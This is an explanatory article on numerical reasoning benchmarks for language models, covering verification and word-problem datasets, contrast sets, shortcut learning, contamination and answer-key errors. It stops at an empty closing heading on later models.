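# Numerical reasoning benchmarks for language models and how well their accuracies hold up when the numbers are changed

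## What do numerical reasoning benchmarks measure, and what does it mean to probe them?

A numerical reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to estimate the numeracy of a language model, a program that produces text. Numeracy is the ability to read, compare, convert, estimate and calculate with numbers in text or tables. Each question and its correct answer form an item, and the usual score is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. Because every model answers the same items, developers can compare new models with each other and with older ones.

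Scores have risen fast. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) released 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The models they tested solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of them. Five years later, the strongest models had come close to the maximum score on MATH-500, a selection of 500 of these problems, and the makers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no score on it, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that 29 of 60 benchmarks were saturated, meaning that the best models score so alike, and so near the top, that the benchmark no longer separates them. They add that saturation means a task is solved only if the benchmark was valid to begin with.

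High accuracy on a benchmark is evidence of numeracy only to the extent that a model without numeracy would have scored lower. Evaluators can check this with probes, which are copies of benchmark items, each edited to test one particular ability. They compare the model's accuracy on the probes with its accuracy on the originals.

### Two kinds of task

In a verification task, the model judges whether a statement agrees with some evidence, such as a table or a document. It chooses its answer from a small fixed set, and the correct answer is the item's label. For *TabFact*, a widely used verification dataset, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) paid workers to write 118,275 statements about 16,573 Wikipedia tables. Each statement either follows from its table (True) or conflicts with it (False). One table lists five incumbents in Californian congressional races, three marked as Democrats and two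 as Republicans. The statement that there are three Democratic incumbents is labelled True, and a statement that there are two Democrats and three Republicans is labelled False. The wording of the second statement doesn't show that it is false, so a model that works from the table has to count rows.

Scoring is simple. If there are K items, Lₖ is the correct label of item k and L̂ₖ is the model's answer, then

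accuracy = (1/K) × Σ 1[L̂ₖ = Lₖ],

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. What a given accuracy is worth depends on how the labels divide. The TabFact test set has roughly as many true statements as false ones, so a model that answers True to everything gets about 50%.

Real claims are less evenly spread across labels. *QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) collects 15,514 claims involving quantities or dates that professional fact-checkers had already rated, and sorts the verdicts into True, False and Conflicting. Fact-checkers mostly target false claims, and about 58% of the claims are False. A model that always answered False would reach 57% accuracy on the test portion, but the paper reports macro-F1 instead. For each label, macro-F1 combines how often the model is right when it uses the label with how many of the label's real cases it finds, then averages the results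 with equal weight for each label. On this measure, the always-False model scores about 24 out of 100, while the best system in the original study reached 58.32.

A word problem is a short story that ends in a question whose answer is a number to be calculated. The best-known collection is GSM8K, about 8,500 grade-school problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues commissioned from human writers for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and divides them equally among 16 people, and the question is how many each person eats. The four batches make 8 dozen cookies, or 96, so each person eats 96 ÷ 16 = 6.

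Accuracy is again the share of items answered correctly, but here the evaluator compares only the final number with the answer key, so faulty working that happens to reach the correct number earns full credit. A model that gives the same number every time scores close to zero, because the answers don't come from a small set of options. Some items are flawed or misleading. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that just under 2% of GSM8K's problems contain errors serious enough to invalidate them, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a GSM8K question, more or less an accidental trick question, that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly got wrong and that people get wrong too.

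MATH uses the same format for harder material, with seven subjects, five levels of difficulty, and a final answer that the model places in a box. Answers may be fractions, sets or matrices as well as plain numbers, so the scoring software has to treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. This step can change scores a good deal. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, rescored 3,751 models on the 1,324 hardest MATH problems with better software for reading answers (*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, 2025). Average accuracy rose by 4.66 points, although the models themselves had not changed. Scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because the old software could not read answers in boxes.

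Two further datasets fall between these formats. They supply evidence, as a verification task does, and mostly ask for a number, as a word problem does. DROP, by Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), has 96,567 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, many of which require adding, counting or sorting. In a typical example, the paragraph reports that a painting sold for $16.3 million against a high estimate of $12 million, and the question asks for the difference in dollars (4,300,000). DROP's scoring gives partial credit for overlapping words but none if the number is wrong. This scoring has also produced errors in practice. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post on DROP traced part of a run of very low scores to software that rejected a correct "10" if a line break followed it.

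TAT-QA, by Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2021), has 16,552 questions on tables and accompanying text from 182 financial reports. A correct answer needs the right scale as well as the right digits. For example, to find how much of a company's 2018 revenue did not come from devices, a model must subtract 5,134 from 110,360 and take the scale, millions, from the table's header.

### Four levels of numerical skill

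When a model gets the TAT-QA question wrong, an evaluator can't tell from the score whether it misread the table, missed the scale or subtracted badly. *Exploring the Numerical Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Akhtar, Shankarampeta and colleagues, 2023) classifies numerical skills into four levels so that evaluators can test them separately. A small table about the film *Hulk* can illustrate most of the levels. It lists a release date of June 20, 2003, a running time of 138 minutes, a budget of $137 million and box office takings of $245.4 million.

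The lowest level is representation, the form in which a number appears. A model with this skill treats "2 hours" and "two hours" as the same length of time, and 20-06-2003 as the film's release date. The next level is number sense, a grasp of how large a quantity is in its context. It covers comparing (is the film longer than 120 minutes?), placing a number in a range, converting units and approximating. The third level, manipulation, means sorting numbers or doing simple arithmetic on them, such as subtracting the budget from the box office. Complex reasoning, at the top, combines the other three over several steps and also requires knowledge of the world. The problem about Beth's cookies belongs here because the solver must pick the quantities out of a story and know that a dozen is 12.

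The levels are useful for diagnosis, but the items at each level are only as good as their labels, which are weakest for approximation. In the 2023 paper's examples, the statement that *Hulk* can be watched in about two hours is labeled true, but the statement that it lasts about 150 minutes is labeled false. The film runs 138 minutes, which is closer to 150 than to 120, so a model that fails the second item may still have understood the numbers.

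### One statement and two probes

The profit on *Hulk* is a clearer example. If profit is box office minus budget, the film made 245.4 − 137 = 108.4 million dollars, so the statement that it brought in "$108.4 million profit" is true.

An evaluator can edit this statement in two ways. A label-preserving probe changes the wording or notation but not the correct answer, for example by writing the same profit as 108,400,000 dollars. A label-flipping probe reverses the correct answer, as when Akhtar and colleagues replaced the true figure with "$120.9 million". Two imaginary models can illustrate the difference, one that subtracts and one that always answers True.

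| Statement about *Hulk* | Correct label | Model that subtracts | Model that always answers True |
|---|---|---|---|
| It brought in $108.4 million profit | True | True | True |
| It earned a profit of 108,400,000 dollars | True | True | True |
| It brought in $120.9 million profit | False | False | True |

Both models have perfect accuracy on the first two rows, and adding a hundred more rewordings would not distinguish them. Only the third row does, but it would be no better as a test by itself, since a model that always answers False passes it. Most of the models in the 2023 study lost more accuracy on flipped statements than on reworded ones.

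How much a flipped statement tests depends on the wrong figure it uses. $120.9 million is a reasonable choice because it has the same unit and number of digits as the true figure, and neither figure appears in the table, so a model can't judge the statement by matching numbers. But a rough estimate is enough to reject it, since 245 minus 137 is a little under 110. A model would need exact subtraction to reject a profit of $108.5 million, but almost no arithmetic to reject $9 billion.

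*NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) applies the same edits to ordinary prose, using claims from QuanTemp. A label-preserving probe replaces "12" with "twelve", while a label-flipping probe might replace it with "fifteen". In another example, revenue of 5,000,000 dollars becomes fifty million. Claims are flipped only from True to False, because almost any wrong figure makes a true claim false, but correcting one number may not make a false claim true if it is also wrong for other reasons. The right answer to every flipped claim is therefore False, which affects how the results should be interpreted.

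### Changing the numbers in a word problem

A word problem has no label to reverse, but it can be turned into a variant, which has new numbers or names but the same method of solution, so its answer must be recalculated. For example, if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, each person gets 6. If she bakes six batches instead, the steps are the same, but she has 144 cookies and each person gets 9.

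The counterpart here of the model that always answers True is a model that has memorized the answer 6 from seeing the cookie problem in its training data. It gets the original right, and probably also the version where Beth becomes Maria, because changing the name doesn't change the answer. It fails when the number of batches changes. A correct answer is also stronger evidence here than in verification, because random guessing gets half the flipped statements right but would rarely produce 9.

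The new numbers have to suit the problem. With five batches there would be 120 cookies and each person would get seven and a half, which is an odd answer for a grade-school exercise and perhaps a harder one. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by turning GSM8K problems into templates. They replaced the names and numbers with slots, set a range for each number, and added conditions, such as that the answer be whole. A program fills the slots and works out the new answer. They generated 50 versions from each of 100 templates, for 5,000 problems in all. They kept the new numbers close in size to the old ones because they wanted to test whether models could still reason through the problem, and larger numbers would have tested arithmetic as well.

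### Contrast sets and adversarial examples

A contrast set is an original item together with slightly edited versions of it, most of which have a different correct answer. The term comes from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020). A model passes only if it gets every item in the set right. The true statement about *Hulk* and its flipped partner form a contrast set of two items.

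Contrast sets differ from adversarial examples, which Gardner and colleagues call "almost the methodological opposite". An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the model's answer changes while the correct answer stays the same. For example, an attacker might keep rewording the $108.4 million statement until a model switches from True to False, even though the statement is still true. With a contrast set, the model typically fails by keeping its answer when the correct one changes, such as still answering True after the profit is changed to $120.9 million.

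The two also differ in how people make them. An attacker needs a particular model to target, while Gardner and colleagues want the editors of a contrast set to work without seeing any model's answers, since seeing them would skew the items towards that model's weaknesses. DROP carries some of this risk, because Dua and colleagues accepted a question from their workers only if BiDAF, a reading-comprehension system from 2017, could not answer it. This made the questions harder, especially for BiDAF.

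Label-preserving probes, like adversarial examples, change a question but not its correct answer. An evaluator creates these probes by applying a rule, such as writing digits as words, to every suitable item, and keeps the results whether or not a model answers correctly. Accuracy on the probes therefore estimates how often that kind of rewording causes a model to make mistakes. Adversarial examples cannot provide that estimate for the model under attack, because the attacker keeps only the attempts that made the model fail.

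## How can a model score well without reasoning about the numbers?

The model that always answers True and the model that has memorized the answer to the cookie problem are extreme cases, but real models can gain accuracy in similar ways. They can use a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on a test set without requiring the ability the test should measure. They can also benefit from contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test items or close copies of them.

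### Skewed answers

QuanTemp's uneven labels reward a model that always answers False, and datasets with many more possible answers can be skewed too. Gardner and colleagues noticed that in DROP, "2" is the most frequent answer to questions beginning "How many". A model that has learned this can beat a blind guess by reading only those two words. They also noticed that questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the paragraph, so a model can often pick the earlier event from its position in the text, without comparing dates. In their contrast set for DROP, which the next section describes, they deliberately reordered events.

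The effect of skew is easiest to measure when researchers report the score from always giving the most common answer. *EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) assembles five sets of sentence pairs involving quantities. For each pair, the model decides whether the second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from the first, the premise. One set contains 250 pairs of economics headlines from Reddit. Always giving the most common answer scores 58.4% on this set, and none of the trained models did as well. The best of them reached 55.2%, which might look like modest skill if compared only with the roughly 33% expected from guessing randomly among the three possible answers.

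### Clues in the statement alone

In a verification task, the wording of a statement can reveal its label. If writers often make statements false by adding "not" or "never", a model can treat those words as signs of falsehood and ignore the table. Evaluators usually check for this with a partial-input baseline, a model trained and tested on only part of each item, such as the statement without its table. If this model is more accurate than always guessing the most common label, the extra accuracy must come from clues in the wording or from background knowledge.

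Chen and colleagues designed TabFact to make it hard to judge a statement without its table. Their workers made false statements by rewriting true ones, keeping the style and length, and were not allowed to simply add "not". True and false statements have the same average length, 13.8 words. The precaution seems to have worked, since models that see only the statements score close to chance. BERT, a language model from 2018, gets 50.5% on the test set this way, according to *Logic-level Evidence Retrieval and Graph-based Verification Network for Table-based Fact Verification* (2021). The newer RoBERTa gets 52.1% in *Joint Verification and Reranking for Open Fact Checking Over Tables* (2020).

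Such baselines also help in judging models that have access to evidence. The 2020 paper's system searched all of Wikipedia's tables for evidence and reached 53.6% accuracy with one table and 55.8% with three. The second figure is almost six points above chance but less than four above RoBERTa without any table. Even that smaller gain may come from background information in other tables rather than from checking the right one.

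*Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (2021) reports a similar test, in which researchers deleted the question from word problems and left only the story. Without the question, a reader can't tell whether the story about Beth calls for the number of cookies, the number of dozens or each person's share. A solver that gets such items right has presumably learned which calculation usually goes with which kind of story. The researchers built a new collection, SVAMP, that was harder to solve this way. Accuracy without the question was half as high on SVAMP as on an older collection, ASDiv-A, and less than half as high as on another, MAWPS.

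Recent evaluations tend to prompt a model without training it first, which makes a test without the table harder to interpret on true-or-false items. *TableSeek* (2026) reports scores near zero for Qwen3-30B on TCR-Bench, a set of table questions, when the model saw no tables. The researchers did not report the same test for TabFact because, they said, a model might lean towards False. This is likely, since their TabFact prompt includes an instruction to answer false whenever the table does not verify the statement. A model that followed this instruction with no table would answer False every time and get about half the items right, whether or not the wording contained clues. A baseline trained on the statements doesn't have this problem.

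The evidence given to a model can also contain the answer. When V and colleagues collected web pages as evidence for QuanTemp, they left out fact-checking sites, where a system could have found the verdict.

### Simple rules on quantities

A partial-input baseline can't detect a shortcut that uses both the statement and the evidence. With numbers, the obvious shortcut is to label a statement true if its figures appear in the evidence and false otherwise. A model could also match the words instead and make little use of the figures.

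EQUATE tested a classifier that read only the hypothesis, and it never beat always giving the most common answer by more than 1.8 percentage points. The classifier had been trained on a different dataset, so this mainly shows that clues from that dataset did not carry over. Models that read both sentences did much better on some sets than on others. GPT, OpenAI's 2018 language model, scored 72.2% on pairs from CNN news stories, where always giving the most common answer scores 50.7%. On pairs made from arithmetic problems it scored 50.0%, which is chance. In a typical arithmetic pair, Gary had 73 dollars and spent 55 on a pet snake, and the model must decide whether it follows that he has 18 left.

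Ravichander and colleagues tested what GPT was using on the news stories by changing a number in pairs where the hypothesis followed from the premise. For example, changing the number of people killed in a crash from 79 to 80 in the hypothesis made it contradict the premise. On 218 such pairs, GPT's accuracy fell from 72.04% to 51.18%, and the researchers concluded that it relied on the words more than the numbers. They are probably right, but the drop somewhat overstates this reliance, because 42.7% of GPT's errors on the altered pairs were answers of "neutral", meaning that the premise does not settle the matter. In its other errors, which made up about 28% of the altered pairs, GPT accepted the wrong number.

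The researchers also built Q-REAS, which applies fixed rules to quantities. It extracts each number with its unit, discards comparisons between different units, and looks for a sum, difference or other combination of the premise's numbers that gives the number in the hypothesis. It scored 71.5% on the arithmetic pairs, where no neural model scored above 50.7%. Its accuracy on the news pairs rose from 75.36% to 98.1% when the numbers were altered.

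The 98.1% doesn't establish near-perfect numeracy. A program that only checked whether the numbers matched would also do very well, because every altered pair contains a mismatch and has the same correct answer. Q-REAS has trouble when the numbers match but the meanings differ. It can't tell "Two people were injured in the attack" from "Two people perpetrated the attack", since both mention two people. A test that changes only the numbers can therefore give a high score to a system that uses little information besides the numbers.

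### Why a held-out test set does not reveal these shortcuts

Developers normally test a model on items held out of its training. This is a reasonable guard against memorization, but not against the use of skewed answers, clues in the wording or simple rules on quantities. Dataset builders usually collect all the items in one process and then divide them at random. If "2" is the most common answer in the training portion, it will also be the most common in the test portion, and a model that has learned to say "2" will score higher for it. Collecting a larger test set in the same way doesn't help, as Gardner and colleagues point out, because the new items will have similar biases.

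*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) turned this argument into a statistical test. The paper starts from the strong assumption that no single simple feature should help predict the label in a proper test of language understanding. One such feature is the presence of the word "three" in a statement. Whether there are three Democratic incumbents depends on the table, so half of the statements containing "three" should be true and half false. The paper writes this as p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5, where xᵢ is the feature and y is the label.

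They then model what biased writers do to a dataset. Suppose that whenever a writer comes up with a false statement containing "three", there is a probability r that the writer throws it away and starts again. The expected share of true statements among those with "three" becomes

1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0 the share is one half, and with r = 1 every such statement is true. A feature counts as an artefact if the share observed in the dataset, p̂, differs from one half by a statistically significant amount. The test statistic is

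z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n),

where n is the number of times the feature occurs. If there are more than two labels, the expected share changes accordingly, for example to one third.

Even a small bias can matter in a large dataset. Say r is 0.2, so that about 55.6% of the statements with "three" are true. With 100 such statements, z is about 1.1, which could easily be chance. With 10,000, z is about 11, well above the cut-off of about 5 for testing 28,000 words at the 1% level with a correction for the number of tests, as was done for one dataset. The larger dataset also gives a model far more examples from which to learn the same bias.

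This assumption can be disputed, because a film review containing "amazing" really is more likely to be positive, and real-world claims with certain kinds of figures may really be false more often. Gardner and colleagues accept that such correlations are useful for building a good classifier, but they argue that a test of understanding should not reward them. Their argument seems easier to accept for numeracy than for sentiment, because a number is right or wrong only in relation to some evidence.

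A significant correlation between a word and a label doesn't prove that a model uses it, so the researchers also tested a model's behavior. They trained it on SNLI, a general dataset of sentence pairs, and then gave it single words as input. The words most strongly tied to a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 points more than the words least tied to it. As the researchers acknowledge, one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the effect could be different in full sentences.

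The same analysis shows that, under simplifying assumptions, editing items to remove artefacts eliminates the bias in practice only if the edits change the label about half the time. If every edit flips the label, a word that survives the edit is still informative, but it now predicts the opposite answer. This is only a guideline, since human edits don't satisfy the assumptions, but it fits the two edited datasets examined. Most of the artefacts disappeared from a set of yes-or-no questions, where a typical word went with a changed label 43% of the time, but not from a set of film reviews, where every edit changed the label.

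### Contamination

A held-out set is no use if its items are in the training data, and developers now train models on much of the public internet. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes this from a milder problem, in which the model has seen many similar questions. A model that has seen only three GSM8K-style problems may have to reason about the fourth, but after 10,000 it may be able to complete the next one from a familiar pattern.

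One way to measure the combined effect is to write a new test as similar to the old one as possible. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K. They hired people to write grade-school problems after seeing three GSM8K examples, and had others solve each problem without seeing the intended answer. From 2,108 problems they selected 1,205, called GSM1k, so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's. People asked to find the one new problem in a group of five succeeded 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Another group solved slightly more new problems than old ones in 15 minutes (4.36 against 4.07 on average), so if a model scores lower on GSM1k, the reason is unlikely to be that the new problems are harder.

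Accuracy dropped by up to 8% on GSM1k. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size did worse, while the strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. The models that lost accuracy could still do a good deal of arithmetic. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it solved more than half of the new problems.

Memorization explains only part of these drops. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test items, on the theory that a model assigns higher probability to text it was trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (the abstract gives the same number as r², which would make the link stronger). But one of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models' accuracy hardly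 dropped, even though their training data contained a few GSM8K items. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on similar problems, or picked the version of a model that did best on GSM8K. Either would raise the score even if the model had never been trained on a test item.

More direct evidence came from asking models to finish the questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and correctly answered 53.6%. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, completed 3.8% and correctly answered 2.4%. When one problem was cut off at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", a related Qwen model supplied the rest of the question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and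 correctly answered 7. On problems newer than the model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none and correctly answered 2%. This test is also a partial-input baseline, since the models were not shown the ends of the questions.

The contamination had already misled researchers. Several groups had found that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 after training with random rewards, which should teach a model nothing about mathematics. When Wu and colleagues repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains.

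The completion test also makes errors, which *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured on seven models. Some endings are easy to guess. Given the first 80% of recent competition problems, the models reproduced the rest exactly in 8.6% of cases, often because only a short request such as "Find m+n" remained. They never did so when given 60% or less of the text, so guessable endings are unlikely to explain the 54.6% for Qwen. Anand also excluded any completion that models from other families could produce, which left 11.4% of MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and under 2% for each of the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family.

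The test can also miss contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had completed 54.6% of the problems, but when Anand tested a version that DeepSeek had trained further, it completed only 2.6%. That version may still benefit from having seen the problems even though it can no longer recite them, though Anand does not claim to have proved this. Wu and colleagues reported similar memorization in the newer Qwen3 series, but Anand found almost none in two small Qwen3 models.

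Contamination scores from different methods are not comparable. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives scores on MATH of 45.9% for Qwen3-4B, 51.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 70.8% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct. Wu and colleagues found only 3.8% for another Llama model. Pythia-1.4B, which *Structural Chain-of-Thought* uses for comparison, scores 14.8%, so a score above zero isn't enough to show memorization. The differences between models are more informative than any single score, and a score of 70.8% doesn't mean that 70.8% of the correct answers came from memory.

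Another approach is to test models on problems that did not exist when they were trained. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics competitions within hours or days after they took place. They compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American high-school competition, using human results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models did 10% to 20% better on the 2024 problems than expected after this adjustment, and QwQ-Preview-32B did about 40% better. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition whose problems are probably rarer in training data.

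Even a new competition can contain problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online, although these were mostly easy and made little difference to the results. GPT-5 has the highest average in their study, 91.3% over four competitions, but OpenAI released it after those competitions had taken place, so its score is less secure than one from a model that was already public at the time.

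Having solutions online does not measurably raise scores on every benchmark. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compares five models' scores on 88 university-level proof problems with solutions online and 126 without, and finds a tiny difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.32). The paper suggests that proofs are harder to reproduce from memory and that its graders penalize stitched-together fragments. Neither safeguard applies to a benchmark that checks only the final number, as GSM8K does. This explanation is plausible, but the two groups of problems may also differ in difficulty, which could hide an advantage from online solutions.

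### Wrong answer keys

Errors in the answer key, by contrast, make good models look worse. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised items from 15 popular benchmarks to remove wrong and ambiguous ones. They call the results "platinum" benchmarks, one of which is GSM8K-Platinum. Even after the revision, the best models of the time failed some elementary word problems, and these failures could easily have been blamed on bad items before it.

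Wrong answer keys can also hide differences between models. Suppose a test has 1,000 items and 20 have a wrong answer key, roughly the rate Cobbe and colleagues estimated for GSM8K. Two models give the true answer to those 20 and are marked wrong. On the other 980, the first model makes 1 mistake and the second makes 10. Their reported accuracies are 97.9% and 97.0%, which most readers would treat as a tie, although the second model makes ten times as many real mistakes.

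If about 2% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that always reasoned correctly would score about 98%. A higher score would be a reason to suspect that the model had seen the key, because it would otherwise be unlikely to reproduce many of the wrong answers.

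## How are contrast sets built, and what did they show about numbers?

Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets in 2020 to expose shortcuts that work throughout a test set. In DROP, for example, a model can often identify the earlier of two events from the events' positions in the paragraph. If an editor swaps only the two dates, this shortcut gives the wrong answer, but a model that compares the dates still answers correctly.

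### Building a contrast set

Building a contrast set starts with a list of the abilities the dataset should test. For a dataset about numbers, these might include counting, sorting, subtracting and putting events in order. Editors then take items from the test set and make small changes to each that target the listed abilities. The changes shouldn't introduce a new kind of challenge, because the purpose is to test the original abilities more thoroughly.

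Gardner and colleagues want a dataset's creators to do the editing, since they know best what the dataset should measure. They would also like the contrast set to be released with the dataset, because editors who start later already know how existing models behave, and this may influence their choices. Editors may not look at a model's answers, except on a handful of early edits to see which abilities are worth the effort. Developers don't get similar edits as training data, because a model could learn new shortcuts from them.

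Contrast sets are fairly quick to build. For most of the ten datasets in the 2020 study, an edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 edits.

### Scoring the whole set

Let x be an original item with correct answer y, and let d(x, x′) measure how different another item x′ is from it. A contrast set is a sample of items close to x, each with its own correct answer:

C(x) ⊆ {(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

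where ε is a small distance. Editors usually choose items for which y′ ≠ y. In practice nobody calculates d, and the experts judge for themselves whether an edited item is close enough.

Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which the model answers every item correctly. If there are N sets and ŷ(x′) is the model's answer to x′, then

consistency = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[ŷ(x′) = y′ for every (x′, y′) in C(xᵢ)],

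where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the published results, each set includes the original item.

Two models with the same accuracy can differ widely on this score. In the made-up example below, five contrast sets have four items each, and both models answer 16 of the 20 items correctly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1, correct answers | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
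| Set 2, correct answers | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Set 3, correct answers | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Set 4, correct answers | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Set 5, correct answers | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Accuracy on single items | 80% | 80% |
| Contrast consistency | 80% | 20% |

Model A fails on whatever the fifth set requires but is reliable on the other sets. Model B misses one item in almost every set, which could happen if its answers didn't change in response to one kind of edit.

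Consistency also depends on the size of the sets. A model with an independent 80% chance of answering each item correctly would answer every item correctly in 64% of two-item sets but only 41% of four-item sets, so consistency scores from sets of different sizes aren't comparable.

### The DROP contrast set

Three annotators spent about 16 hours making and checking 947 edited items for DROP, whose paragraphs are mainly about football games, censuses and wars. The edited items belong to 623 contrast sets, so a typical set has an original and one or two edits.

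The annotators made three kinds of edit. First, they added reasoning steps. Many football questions already needed several, such as finding the lengths of a team's first and last touchdowns and subtracting them, but questions about censuses and wars rarely did. Second, they inverted part of a question, for example by changing "shortest" to "longest". Third, they changed the order of events by rearranging the question or the paragraph, or by swapping the dates.

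Gardner and colleagues tested MTMSN, a BERT-based system for DROP questions. Its F1, DROP's partial-credit score, fell 25.7 points, from 79.9 on the original items to 54.2 on the edited ones, the largest decline among the ten datasets. Consistency was 39.0% when answers with an F1 above 0.8 counted as correct.

The consistency figure adds little to the other two. If we treat F1 as the share of correct answers and assume MTMSN's errors are random, the model would pass about 43% of the sets with one edit (0.799 × 0.542) and 23% of those with two. By this rough calculation, a consistency of 39.0% is not surprisingly low.

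The drop also reflects more than how MTMSN handled numbers, because many of the edits didn't change any numbers. Changing "How many countries" to "Which countries" turns a question about a number into one about names. Reversing the order in which a question mentions two events doesn't change the correct answer. Of the edits to the order of events, only those that changed the dates required the model to respond to different numbers.

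The researchers sorted 100 of the edited items by type, and the results are evidence against another possible explanation for the drop, that some edited items were harder because they needed more steps.

| Kind of edit | Share of the 100 items | MTMSN's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding reasoning steps | 38% | 67.5 |
| Inverting part of the question | 37% | 53.2 |
| Changing the order of events | 25% | 47.3 |

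MTMSN did best on the items with added steps. Without them, its average on this sample would have been about 51 instead of 57. This evidence is limited because the groups are small and the paper doesn't give MTMSN's scores on the matching originals. The researchers didn't test themselves on DROP's contrast set. On four others, their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, so people might also find the DROP edits somewhat harder.

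A later experiment made questions simpler instead. In *Break, Perturb, Build*, Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2021) used software to split DROP questions into steps, alter the steps and write new questions. One alteration removes a step. For example, a question about the adult population of Cunter, excluding seniors, becomes one about its whole adult population. TASE, a DROP system from 2020, scored almost 50 points lower on these shortened questions than on the originals.

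Some of the shortened questions were faulty, but human checkers accepted 82.4% of those they saw, so bad questions can't account for most of the decline. UnifiedQA, a general question-answering model that was much weaker on DROP overall, did at least as well on the shortened questions as on the originals. TASE had probably become too specialized in the kinds of questions that are common in DROP.

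### SVAMP

A year after the first contrast sets, *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* applied a similar method to word problems. It built SVAMP by taking 100 single-operation problems from ASDiv-A and editing them in nine ways. The edits fall into three groups, which can be illustrated with the following problem. Jack has 8 pens and Mary has 5. Jack gives Mary 3 pens. How many pens does Jack have now (8 − 3 = 5)?

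The first group of edits changes the question, for example to how many pens Mary has now (5 + 3 = 8). The second changes the reasoning, for example by having Mary give 3 pens to Jack instead, so that he has 8 + 3 = 11. The third changes only the presentation, such as by mentioning the gift before the starting numbers, and the answer is still 5. Most of these edits keep the numbers and test whether a model chooses the right operation.

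The researchers wrote 1,098 problems for SVAMP without using any model's answers. They dropped 98 that needed more than two operations, and a volunteer from outside the project checked the remaining 1,000. SVAMP resembles a collection of contrast sets, but the paper scores each problem separately and so gives no consistency figure. SVAMP also makes more use of edits that preserve the answer than contrast sets do. In 467 of the problems, the presentation was changed, sometimes along with other edits.

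The best model in the study was Graph2Tree, which converts a problem into an arithmetic expression. The researchers also designed a model to ignore word order. For SVAMP, they trained both models on the two older collections, MAWPS and ASDiv-A.

| Accuracy | MAWPS | ASDiv-A | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph2Tree, whole problem | 88.7% | 82.2% | 43.8% |
| Graph2Tree, question removed | 77.7% | 64.4% | 30.8% |
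| Model that ignores word order | 77.9% | 51.2% | 18.3% |

On MAWPS, Graph2Tree's accuracy fell by only 11 points without the question in its input. The limited model shows how such scores are possible. It usually based its answer on a single word, such as "every", which it associated with multiplication. In one problem, John delivered 3 letters at every house and visited 8 houses, and the model correctly calculated 3 × 8 = 24 letters. When the problem instead gave the 24 letters and asked for the number of houses, the model still multiplied, calculating 3 × 24 = 72.

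Models score low on SVAMP when the question is removed, partly because of the dataset's design. Many of its problems share a story but have different questions, so a model given only the story can't get them all right. This makes SVAMP a better test of whether a model uses the question, but other clues may remain.

The low score on whole problems has more than one cause. Some edits added a second operation, and Graph2Tree solved only 17.8% of the two-operation problems. It solved 51.9% of the one-operation problems, still far below its 82.2% on ASDiv-A, which also includes some two-operation problems. It had particular difficulty with extra numbers, solving 78.3% of SVAMP problems that mention two numbers and 25.4% of those that mention three, where it has to identify the relevant ones.

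Models also scored lower on SVAMP because its problems were unfamiliar. When the researchers added some SVAMP problems to the training data and tested on others made from different originals, the best accuracy rose to about 65%, closing more than half of the gap with ASDiv-A.

### Later models on SVAMP

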